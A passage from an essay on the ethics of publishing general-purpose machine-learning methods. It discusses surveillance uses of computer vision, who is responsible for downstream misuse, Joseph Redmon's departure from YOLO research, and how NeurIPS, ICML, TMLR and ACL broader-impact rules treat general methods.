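These examples show what could happen. The most ambitious study of what people have done with published methods is *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, which Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Computer vision is the part of machine learning that interprets images. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a summary for journalists, the team analysed more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents. The papers came from a long-running conference, and the patents cited them.

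The researchers also read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. Nature Asia reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. With samples of this size, chance could shift either figure by six or seven percentage points, but both would still be large majorities. Some of the documents dealt with parts of the body, such as faces, and others with people doing everyday things, such as shopping, or with the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

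The researchers read the papers by hand partly because the vocabulary hid what the papers were about. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, they explain that "object detection" can mean finding anything in an image, and that authors often call people objects too. A paper can therefore present a method as general even though it will mainly be used to detect people. Agre had noticed a similar looseness in the word "planning".

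A car that brakes for pedestrians has to extract data about humans, and so does a program that finds tumours in scans. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that about 90% of computer vision is harmful. The researchers could fairly answer that a system able to track pedestrians for their safety can also track them for the police, which is a good reason to call the work surveillance-enabling. But whether a method has an even effect depends on the balance between its good and harmful uses, and counting the work in a category that includes both the safe car and the police camera can't measure that balance.

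A patent also doesn't show that a technology was deployed. Companies patent many things they never build, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) reports only that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies. Patents are a skewed sample of uses too, since an ecologist who counts zebras in photographs has little reason to patent anything. On the other hand, some surveillance will be missing from the public record. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, a separate study by a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the research literature leaves out classified work and unpublished work by companies. The evidence therefore overstates surveillance in some ways and understates it in others, and it is hard to tell which error is larger.

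The fivefold rise is a count of papers, so some of it presumably comes from the growth of computer vision, which by CSET's estimate makes up about a third of published AI research. Most importantly for the premise, a link between a paper and a patent doesn't show what would have happened without the paper, since the company might have built the same camera with an older method. The study is therefore better evidence of which uses B and H consist of than of g_B and g_H, the amounts by which a new method changes them.

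It is still good evidence against the view that the uses of a general method are too varied for anyone to guess. A researcher who improves object detection can reasonably expect many of the objects to be people. Someone who designs an optimiser has much less to go on, because people use the same optimiser to train models for vision, language and nearly everything else.

### When algorithms drive progress

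Uneven effects would matter less if new methods hardly changed what AI systems can do. The academic who told Widder and Nafus that his optimisation method let people do nothing new was making a similar assumption. Recent evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests otherwise. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

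*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. Few methods are more general, because anyone who can score attempts at a task can use it, whether the task is proving theorems or breaking into computers.

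Work on general algorithms therefore has large combined effects, and researchers can't dismiss the question of whether a method helps all uses equally by saying that only data and chips matter. A single new optimiser may still make no difference. Most published ones probably contributed nothing to Claude, and the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which algorithms it used or how much each one helped. But a researcher who hopes her method will be one of the few that matter should expect it to matter for harmful uses too.

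More efficient training can also weaken rules based on computing power. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, so a very capable model may now fall outside it. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, raises a similar worry about international agreements. Under one proposal, researchers could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would watch every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If smaller groups can also exploit them, the inspectors will miss some. Another forum user replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have needed more computing power.

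This effect is uneven in a fairly predictable way, because a group planning an attack gains much more from avoiding inspection than a hospital does. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, and in June 2026 Anthropic proposed cutting it to a tenth. Another tenfold improvement in efficiency would cancel out that cut.

Anthropic treats knowledge of methods as consequential. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that the methods would be valuable to whoever obtained them. It is not an admission that they are dangerous, since any company would keep such secrets from its competitors.

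Discovering such methods is expensive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

In this model, doubling computing power while labour stays the same raises the rate of progress by about 37%. Laboratories with many chips can therefore find new algorithms that others can't afford to look for. But once somebody publishes an algorithm, everyone else can use it without repeating the experiments. If it works well on small models, publication helps poorer laboratories and criminals most, since they couldn't have found it themselves. If it resembles Davidson's mixture of experts, publication mainly helps other companies that can already afford enormous training runs.

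## Who is responsible for what others do with a method

An author who expects criminals to use her algorithm can still argue that they will be responsible for their crimes. Many developers seem to accept this premise of user responsibility. The developers who took part in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm, but still placed the main responsibility on their users.

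Four arguments support the premise. Each combines a principle about responsibility with a claim about methods research.

| Argument | Principle | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | People answer only for results they could have foreseen | Authors of general methods can't foresee later uses |
| Intervening choice | Someone who freely chooses to do harm is the only person who answers for it | Harmful uses come from the free choices of users |
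| Replaceability | People answer only for harm that would not have happened without them | Someone else would have published the method anyway |
| Small contribution | People don't answer for effects too small to matter | One paper adds too little to matter |

### What an author can foresee

People can foresee a kind of harm without knowing the details. A landlord who leaves a stair broken can't tell which tenant will fall, or when, but most people would still blame him if a tenant broke a leg. The principle is therefore plausible only if it covers any kind of harm that a person could have foreseen with reasonable effort. Nobody who designs an optimiser can list the products that will depend on it in ten years, but by that standard some researchers who develop general methods can still foresee quite a lot.

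Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that finds and labels objects fast enough to follow live video. In *YOLOv3*, a report on the third version, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) ended by asking what people would do with such detectors. In a joking tone, they predicted that technology companies would use them to harvest personal information and hinted that armies would kill people with them, but they hoped most users would do harmless things such as counting zebras. *Gold-YOLO* (2023), a paper on a later detector in the same family, lists military reconnaissance and target recognition for drones among the detector's risks.

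When authors don't mention a harm, their silence is weak evidence that they couldn't have foreseen it. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) presents a better way to find very small objects in images. The paper answers yes to a checklist question about whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, but its explanation lists only benefits, such as traffic monitoring and safety inspection. The checklist gives surveillance as an example of a negative impact, and a better way to find very small objects could help detect people in drone images.

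Sometimes a method's mathematics shows who will gain power from it. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015), a lecture to cryptographers after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, gives the example of identity-based encryption. It lets Alice send Bob a secret message using only his email address, without looking up a key. But a central authority must issue everyone's secret keys, so it can read all their messages, and a government that wants to read them can pressure the authority. The scheme's designer can see this without predicting who will use the scheme, and can reduce the risk by splitting the authority's master key among several parties.

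An ordinary optimiser has no such visible tendency, so its author has a good defence against blame for any particular harm, which is that they could not have foreseen it. Rogaway accepts that foresight often fails, but thinks scientists must still investigate the likely effects of their work and then decide what they will and won't do.

### When someone else makes the choice

One person's responsibility for a harm doesn't necessarily reduce another's. The argument from intervening choice gets much of its appeal from the opposite assumption, that responsibility is a fixed amount and the author of a method is free of whatever share the user bears. But a burglar who brings a driver isn't half as guilty as one who works alone, and the driver is guilty too. Likewise, an officer who orders an unlawful drone strike can be fully responsible for it while the people who knowingly supplied his software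 also share some blame.

The user's choice still matters. Someone who supplies a tool is usually less responsible for harm than the person who uses it to do harm, particularly if the supplier neither knew about the harm nor could have stopped it. This is a reason to hold authors less responsible than users, but under the principle authors have no responsibility at all.

The argument also assumes that users know what they are choosing. A student whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was building software to detect cancer, but he didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how much light came through it, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data. A hospital that relied on such software could miss tumours without having chosen to take that risk. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users may not know about a risk because suppliers keep information to themselves, because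 suppliers don't realise they have created it, or because it appears only when parts from different suppliers interact. The paper proposes keeping the user as the main responsible party, but also holding suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

### If somebody else would have published it

Researchers often have good reason to think they are replaceable. Redmon and Farhadi wrote that they had mostly taken good ideas from other people. When Redmon later stopped working on YOLO, other developers carried on, and by June 2020 the newsletter Import AI (2020) was reporting on a new version.

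But a paper can have an effect even if its contents were certain to appear, by making them appear sooner. Suppose a method for imitating voices lets fraudsters steal $2 million a month, and its author publishes it in March, a month before a rival would have. If banks will stop accepting voices as passwords in December regardless, the fraudsters get an extra month and steal another $2 million. If the banks start work only when the method appears, and need nine months, they also finish a month sooner, so the fraudsters steal $18 million either way, though partly from different people. Publishing early therefore does more harm when the date of the defence is fixed. Hospitals may also get a useful method a month earlier, so an author who considers timing has to count that benefit too.

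By an older measure of accuracy, YOLOv3 scored about the same as a rival called RetinaNet but took 51 milliseconds per image instead of 198. That is about 20 images a second instead of five, which could be enough to follow a moving person whom the slower detector would lose. Somebody else would presumably have closed the gap eventually, but people had a fast detector sooner because Redmon and Farhadi published theirs.

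The replaceability argument assumes that people aren't responsible for harm that would have happened without them, which is doubtful. If two people each independently put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup, the victim would have died even if only one of them had done it, so by this principle neither is responsible for the death. And if a researcher isn't responsible for fraud committed with her method because a rival would have published the same method, she also can't take credit for cures that the method makes possible.

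Replaceability also depends on what other researchers decide. If ten laboratories each publish the same method because the other nine will, each is right that it can't prevent the resulting harm alone, but together they could have prevented it.

### A thousand harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that challenges the argument from small contributions. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each turns the dial on his victim's machine a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their procedure, so that each presses a button that turns the dial once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If people were not to blame for imperceptible effects, the torturers could have become innocent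 by changing their procedure. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause serious harm.

In research, the harm may instead arrive all at once. Suppose a thousand papers each make face recognition slightly more accurate, and a government will buy a system to track dissidents once its error rate falls below a certain level. Most of the papers make no difference to the purchase, but one brings the error rate below that level. If the government uses the system to imprison 5,000 people, an author with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having written that paper should still count an average of five prisoners against their own paper.

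The comparison is unfair to researchers in one important way, because the torturers knowingly did only harm, whereas papers on object detection also help cars brake for children. An author may reasonably decide that her field does more good than harm, but the small size of her own contribution doesn't help to show that.

### How modular work passes responsibility on

The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed seldom denied that AI could do harm, but they usually thought dealing with that harm was somebody else's job. Engineers build large software systems from modules, self-contained parts that they can use without knowing how they work. This saves a lot of work, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people affected by a system as the concern of whoever works on another module.

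The translation engineer who left final responsibility with his client also would not take full responsibility for the open-source framework he had used, because he hadn't built it. A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye" to some social questions. A researcher working on AI for the military worried more about statistical bias in cyber weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at.

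Any one of these people might have a reasonable excuse, but it is a problem when everyone has one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) similarly describes organisations that spread responsibility over so many roles and teams that nobody can identify one person who must answer for the result. Later work has largely accepted Widder and Nafus's diagnosis. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats it, and Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible practice.

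Some of the engineers acted even without full control. One team removed tools from its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face, into face recognition, which identifies whose it is. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work. Another team had a project to track the movements of garment workers, and the project's videos showed them working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team gave the project low priority, and the client eventually left.

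Widder and Nafus outline three remedies. Companies could keep the modules but record a model's known flaws in a document that travels with it. They could strengthen the links between modules, for instance through contracts and by having customers question their suppliers about data and labour. Or they could give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. The last option would probably catch the most problems, but it takes a lot of time. One team met with community health workers weekly for 19 months, then less often for another six, to produce a patient intake form. The designer of an optimiser would probably struggle to do anything similar, since she has no particular community to meet.

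### Battlefields in calls for basic research

The US Office of Naval Research helped fund Redmon's work, as he mentioned in a footnote to his remark about armies. A researcher funded this way knows of at least one interested party from the start. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) gathered 7,187 documents from the US Defense Department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and used search and statistical tools to choose which to read closely.

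The department defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind. But a 2024 fellowship call that quotes this definition also requires relevance to "long-term national security needs". In a call for work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the army suggests that it could help target artillery. Another call offers money for basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

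In Feigenbaum's story about the early years of DARPA funding, the agency's staff wrote the military justifications and left them out of the researchers' copies. Researchers who answer these newer calls have read the justification before starting work. Like the man who sells pipe-making equipment after the customer has mentioned guns, they can hardly argue that they couldn't have foreseen a military use.

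Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions. Universities use similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research money from the department, has distinguished weapons research from other research in debates about the ethics of this funding. It counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university hadn't built any weapons onto it.

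The documents show what the department hoped to fund, but not which proposals won, how the researchers used the money or what they thought about it. Widder and colleagues present their examples as indicative and don't claim to have surveyed the whole collection. A mathematician could take such a grant, prove a theorem and never contribute to a weapon. But the calls also show how general research can meet a military need. Those from 2017 and 2018 cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls banned it from proposals. A paper on making neural networks more reliable may look entirely general, yet help remove the obstacle that had kept armies from using them. Hospitals also need reliable networks, so this isn't a reason to stop such research, but the researchers can't assume that their work has nothing to do with war.

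### Joseph Redmon stops

In February 2020, NeurIPS announced that authors would have to discuss the broader impact of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked on Twitter for an example of when someone should decide not to submit a paper because of its broader impact. Redmon gave himself as an example. He had loved his research, but had stopped working on computer vision because the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore" (quoted in The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

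Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports Grosse's argument that predicting the effects of AI takes expertise, so professional researchers and organisations should do it instead of the people who write papers. Redmon answered that "it's hard and other people can do it for us" was a really bad argument. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have stayed in computer vision and used his reputation to raise awareness. Others suggested he work only on something like medical imaging.

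Redmon's departure did not stop the development of YOLO, which other people continued, but it seems to have raised more awareness than most papers do. Leaving also did not prevent him from speaking out. In 2026 he spoke at the machine-learning conference ICLR, in the AI for Peace Workshop (2025), whose organisers worry that many researchers don't know how armies might use their work.

He also returned to research. *Code No Evil* reports his view that computer vision has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", but according to Synced he was weighing the risks and benefits of facial recognition in particular. Synced's account fits better with what he did next. According to the page for his talk, *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (2026), he now works at the research institute Ai2, building models of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. This is close to the advice he got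 in 2020 to choose an area with more good uses. Armies also study the Earth from above, so the choice only reduces the risk of misuse.

### Researchers who only write mathematics

Redmon could easily imagine his detector being used to follow a person down a street. Many theorists do work that is much further from any application. Rogaway told his fellow cryptographers, "You hack math and write papers," but argued that they still had political responsibilities, partly because they belonged to a profession. Most of the atomic scientists who campaigned for disarmament had not built the bomb, but their fellow physicists had. Similarly, other computer scientists made mass surveillance possible, and cryptographers know how to make it harder.

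Phillip Rogaway wanted cryptographers to choose problems for their social value and to think twice before accepting military funding. He counted by hand the papers at CRYPTO, a leading conference in the field, that acknowledged outside American funding. Fewer than 15% of them named the Defense Department between 2000 and 2010, but 65% did between 2012 and 2015. The count doesn't show how the money changed the research, though he was sure that it did.

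Dougherty asks for much less: that teachers of the theory of computation spend ten to fifteen minutes after a major proof discussing what it means for systems that people use. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. A company therefore can't keep a promise to verify any program automatically, although it may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Dougherty argues for the proposal but has no data on whether such discussions change what students later do.

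Rogaway gives theorists a reason to choose their problems carefully, and Dougherty shows that a theorem can matter to an ethical question. Neither point makes someone who proves a theorem responsible for everything people do with it. Rice isn't to blame for a company's false advertising because he proved Rice's theorem, but somebody who understands the proof is unusually well placed to correct the advertising.

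### The case for dividing the work

Grosse's argument is better than Redmon's summary of it. Suppose an expert on optimisers spends a day predicting how border agencies will use her new method. She knows little about asylum law or how governments buy software, so her forecast will probably be poor. If she wrongly decides to withhold the method, hospitals lose it as well. A border specialist would make a better forecast in the same day, leaving her free to work on optimisers. A government can also ban one use and permit another, while an author can do little more than publish the method or withhold it. Unlike the author, the government is elected, and voters can remove it if they disagree with its decision.

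Freedom of inquiry has value partly because good uses, like bad ones, are hard to predict. Mathematicians studied the prime factors of whole numbers for centuries before cryptographers built encryption on the difficulty of finding them. Some of that work might never have happened if they had needed to name a benefit first. Freedom also protects researchers from powerful people with their own interests. In 1996, by Rogaway's account, the US National Security Agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving him a grant, but a foundation official refused to block it. Officials with the power to block dangerous methods might well use it first against methods that threaten their own interests.

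People who value this freedom disagree about whether academics should consider the effects of their work. The literary theorist Stanley Fish told professors to do their jobs and leave saving the world to others, while Rogaway wants them to use their freedom to work on problems that governments and companies would prefer they leave alone. Freedom of inquiry mainly limits what others may stop a researcher from doing, and it leaves open what she should choose to do. Similarly, readers can think a newspaper was wrong to print a private citizen's address even if it was free to do so.

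The division of labour also works only if somebody else takes responsibility for how methods are used. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, the ethics paperwork often went to temporary contractors, and one engineer said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. The organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop found no formal place at the main machine-learning conferences for researchers to discuss military uses of their work.

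### What authors still owe

Even if competent specialists study how people use new methods, and regulators listen to them, authors still have to tell the specialists what they know. The inventor of a method that can imitate a person from five photographs is the first to learn that five are enough, and a regulator can't prepare for this if he first hears about it from a victim. This duty requires only an honest description of what has become possible and where the method fails, not a forecast. It goes further than the conference rule that authors need only discuss harms their work leads to directly, because specialists may see a route to harm that the author missed.

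Authors would also have to act on what they happen to learn. Not knowing much about society is a good reason to leave forecasts to others, but it does not excuse ignoring a customer who mentions guns or a funder who mentions artillery. Authors can also take easy precautions, such as leaving out a tool that helps mainly with misuse, without being sure that anyone would misuse the tool.

How much more responsibility an author has depends on the four things that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. The designer of an ordinary optimiser may contribute to a harmful use, but usually has little knowledge of it, control over it or capacity to prevent it. Redmon and Farhadi knew much more about likely uses, but had hardly any control once their code was online. The *Gold-YOLO* paper promises "every effort" to prevent military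 use, which is more than most authors offer, but people who publish a method have few ways to keep such a promise. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least close the account of a customer who misuses it.

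## What conference rules ask of authors of general methods

Authors lose most of their control over a method once they publish it, but a conference can set conditions for accepting the paper. In 2018 twelve computer scientists proposed using this power to make researchers discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, and ICML, TMLR and the language-processing conferences that use ACL Rolling Review now have related rules. Most of these venues make some allowance for general methods, and the exact wording of each allowance determines how much of purpose neutrality the venue has officially accepted.

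### A proposal with no exemption

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; circulated as a blog post three years earlier) proposes that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Most papers already advertised benefits, so authors would mainly have to add harms and support their claims about them with references to research or reputable journalism. As a first test of what is "reasonable", the paper suggests that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. Reviewers could apply this standard to the next paper they review, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

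Hecht and colleagues were strict about disclosure but lenient about publication. They thought conferences should publish even a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. But they thought a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should struggle to get a job or tenure, as a plagiarist does. They were less lenient about grants, because taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that will hurt them.

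They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that researchers already make uncertain predictions whenever they promise benefits, so researchers may as well predict rigorously and include the harms. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, and thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

The answer about uncertainty works well against an author who mentions cancer in her introduction, but less well against one who claims only that her optimiser reaches a low loss in fewer steps, since she has claimed no benefit to society. The proposal's examples include crowdwork platforms, blockchains and social media. People could already observe the side effects of these technologies, so the examples give little guidance to someone designing an optimiser.

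### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a statement of the work's "potential broader impact", covering good and bad outcomes. It referred authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues for guidance. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen", could instead write that the discussion was not applicable. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of it.

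This exemption fitted awkwardly with another part of the call, which required papers on new algorithms to illustrate how the algorithm "might eventually materialize into a machine learning application". An author could therefore describe how her optimiser might help to train a medical classifier, then write in the same paper that she foresaw no particular application. Both could be true, because an illustration isn't a forecast, but an author who can imagine a beneficial use can presumably also imagine a harmful one.

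Researchers disagreed about the requirement from the start. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) reports that Roger Grosse complained it would trivialise important issues and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors write statements about their own impact. Joseph Redmon thought that almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that companies turn research into products very quickly, and called leaving the matter to ethics specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher".

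The next year's programme chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact. Even so, authors now had to fit any discussion of harms such as surveillance into the same page limit as their results, which they had not had to do in 2020.

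In 2020, a NeurIPS spokesman told VentureBeat that a paper flagged for ethical concerns would need a positive assessment from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics. Under the chairs' 2021 rules, ethics reviewers could only comment, and only the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, in extreme cases. NeurIPS kept this arrangement in its 2026 handbook.

In 2023, the NeurIPS question to authors about broader impacts still began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman (2024) in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. The 2026 paper template drops that condition and asks about positive as well as negative impacts. Authors must now justify every answer in a sentence or two, which was optional in 2021, and the answers appear with the published paper. NeurIPS rejects any submission that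 lacks the checklist. It no longer requires a separate section on broader impacts, but it has become stricter about making authors explain why they leave the subject out.

### A code, and a ban on one purpose

NeurIPS also adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) describes it as the result of several years of work. The version in the 2026 handbook is much broader than the checklist question. Under it, researchers should consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure people, whether through "its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". NeurIPS also strongly discourages work that "could be used to deny people rights" such as privacy and liberty.

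Taken literally, this last provision covers nearly every optimiser, since a government could use one to train a model that finds dissidents. Yet authors must declare on the checklist whether their research conforms to the code "in every respect". Presumably almost everyone who designs an optimiser says yes and takes "could be used" to mean something much narrower, such as "is especially suited to".

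The NeurIPS code contains one outright ban based on purpose, which covers research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Suppose one team presents a tracking algorithm as a way to guide missiles towards moving vehicles, and another presents the same algorithm as a general way to follow small objects and tests it on film of birds. NeurIPS would refuse the missile paper but could accept the bird paper, although an army could use the algorithm from either.

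The ban on work whose primary goal is lethality is a clear departure from purpose neutrality, because it treats papers with identical mathematics differently according to their goals. It prevents the conference from giving prestige to weapons research as such. But a general method hardly ever has lethality as its primary goal, so the ban will seldom affect methods research, even when an army has paid for it. The 2020 call had already allowed rejection of work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". ICML's *Research Ethics* has a milder rule, under which researchers who submit papers about weapons should discuss the risks thoughtfully.

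### Direct paths and other paths

The exemption for general methods now depends on whether a method leads directly to a negative application. In its template, NeurIPS expects many papers to be "foundational research" with no particular application, but tells authors to point out any negative application to which there is "a direct path". For example, authors can legitimately mention that a better image generator could be used to make deepfakes, but they need not mention that a generic optimiser could help people make deepfakes faster.

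An author who relies on the exemption still has to choose an answer, and for this question NeurIPS defines "N/A" to mean that the work has no societal impact. The designer of an optimiser can't honestly choose that if she hopes anyone will use it. It would be more accurate to answer "No", which NeurIPS accepts with a justification, and explain that the effects depend on what other people train. In 2020 the same author could have called the whole discussion inapplicable. With the newer form, readers can more easily see that she is leaving out an impact rather than reporting that there is none.

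ICML has moved towards a wider exemption. Its 2024 *Publication Ethics* called for discussion "whenever there are risks associated with the proposed methods", though authors only had to make a reasonable effort to find them. The 2025 version limited this to risks "directly associated" with the work. It added that risks from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside the scope of the research and need not be covered comprehensively. It also weakened other duties. Under the 2024 version, authors writing about weapons were supposed to recommend ways to reduce the risks, while under the 2025 version they "may" do so. ICML kept the 2025 wording for 2026.

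The category of "unforeseeable or speculative" risks is narrower than it looks. It doesn't cover faster production of deepfakes, because NeurIPS foresaw that risk and used it as an example. An author presenting an optimiser at ICML would therefore do better to argue that the risk isn't directly associated with her work.

In practice, researchers who develop general methods may not have to discuss specific consequences at all. ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but its 2026 call still offers a stock sentence for authors who have nothing to add. They may write that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In 2020, NeurIPS also offered theorists a sentence, which said in effect that their work had no foreseeable consequence for society. ICML's version is more honest because authors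 who use it acknowledge that there are consequences, but readers don't learn what they are. ICML does warn authors that the sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. This gives face-recognition researchers a reason to write something better, but it will hardly worry someone designing an optimiser.

TMLR has kept a sentence almost identical to the one ICML dropped, and still expects an explanation "whenever there are risks". It adapted its guidelines from ones that a NeurIPS committee of machine-learning researchers, ethicists and lawyers wrote in 2021. TMLR admits that general-purpose methods are hard to assess but does not exempt them. It asks authors to avoid "excessive speculation" and evaluates submissions partly on the depth of their ethical reflection.

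TMLR advises authors to replace a harmful example, such as sorting people by ethnicity, when it is incidental, but still to mention the possible misuse. The warning is needed because changing the example doesn't change the method. Replacing the example helps because the author no longer treats ethnicity classification as a normal task or releases a finished classifier. But without the warning, readers would be less alert to the misuse than if she had kept the original example.

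ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one, and likewise expects many papers to be foundational. But it encourages authors to discuss risks if they "see a path", direct or not, to any positive or negative application. Someone who designs an optimiser can certainly see a path from that work to deepfakes. ACL Rolling Review only "encourages" the discussion, though, whereas at NeurIPS authors "should" point out a direct path. It's not clear whether ACL Rolling Review's editors meant to ask for more than NeurIPS or preferred gentler wording.

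ACL Rolling Review also lists the environmental cost of training huge models as a risk. A method that needs enormous amounts of electricity does this harm however people use it, so an author can estimate the harm without predicting any use. The NeurIPS chairs gave the same example in 2021. The 2026 template does not include it among the examples under the broader-impacts question, although the NeurIPS code still covers the environment.

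### Four papers under the direct-path test

NeurIPS doesn't define "direct path." One natural way to interpret the term is to count the steps that someone who wants to do harm must still take after reading the paper.

| Contribution | What a malicious user still has to do | Discussion needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic optimiser | Collect data, pay for training, use the model | No |
| Cheaper training recipe | The same, for less money | Probably not |
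| Model that reconstructs a face from a voice | Get a recording and run the model | Yes |
| Pretrained language model | Download it and write instructions | Yes, with safeguards |

Whether a method counts as generic partly depends on which benchmarks its author picks, even for an optimiser, which NeurIPS uses as an example. Suppose an author tests an optimiser only on image generators and reports that they reach the same quality in half the time. The paper is then about training image generators faster, which is much closer to deepfakes. If she replaces half the experiments with speech recognition, the paper looks generic again, although the optimiser is the same.

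A model that reconstructs a face from a voice has a direct path to harm, since somebody could use it to find out what an anonymous caller looks like. When an application like this is inseparable from the contribution, TMLR wants the paper to examine critically whether the merits outweigh the harms, not just list the harms. But the author might describe her contribution as a general way to translate one kind of signal into another, with voices and faces as the demonstration. Reviewers can check that description by asking her to test the method on birdsong and pictures of birds. If it works equally well on birds, the description is fair and the face experiment was incidental. If it works only because of something particular to human heads, such as the way the shape of the jaw affects the voice, the description is misleading.

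The cheaper training recipe is the most troubling case. It resembles the optimiser, so its author can probably leave out the harms. But directness measures the number of steps between a paper and a harm, not the size of the harm. Suppose that deepfake fraud costs victims $50 million a year, and that all harmful uses of machine learning together cost $10 billion. A better image generator that raises the first figure by 2% adds $1 million of harm, and a recipe that raises the second by 0.1% adds $10 million. Under the test, the recipe's author may leave out a harm ten times as large as the one the generator's author should mention. The recipe may also do far more good than the generator, but the test doesn't measure that either.

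NeurIPS lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to mitigate negative impacts. This can reduce harm from energy use but worsen fraud, because fraudsters also benefit from cheaper training. An author who follows this guidance could present a more efficient training recipe only as a way to reduce harm.

A pretrained language model is extremely general but can still have a direct path to harm. It has no particular application, since users can ask it for poems, computer code or propaganda, yet a propagandist who uses it has almost nothing left to build. In a separate question about safeguards, NeurIPS says that developers who release a model with a high risk of misuse should control its use, for example by restricting access or adding safety filters. It recognises that effective safeguards are difficult and asks for a good-faith effort. The exemption for optimisers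 must therefore depend on both their generality and how much work others would still have to do to cause harm.

### Why an exemption makes sense

Anyone can speculate that an optimiser might help terrorists or cure cancer, and a reviewer who knows about optimisers has no good way to check either claim. If a thousand optimisation papers contained the same paragraph about deepfakes, readers would learn nothing from it about any particular paper, and might stop reading such paragraphs. They could then more easily miss the warning in a paper on reconstructing faces. Reviewers already had little attention to spare in 2020, when NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions.

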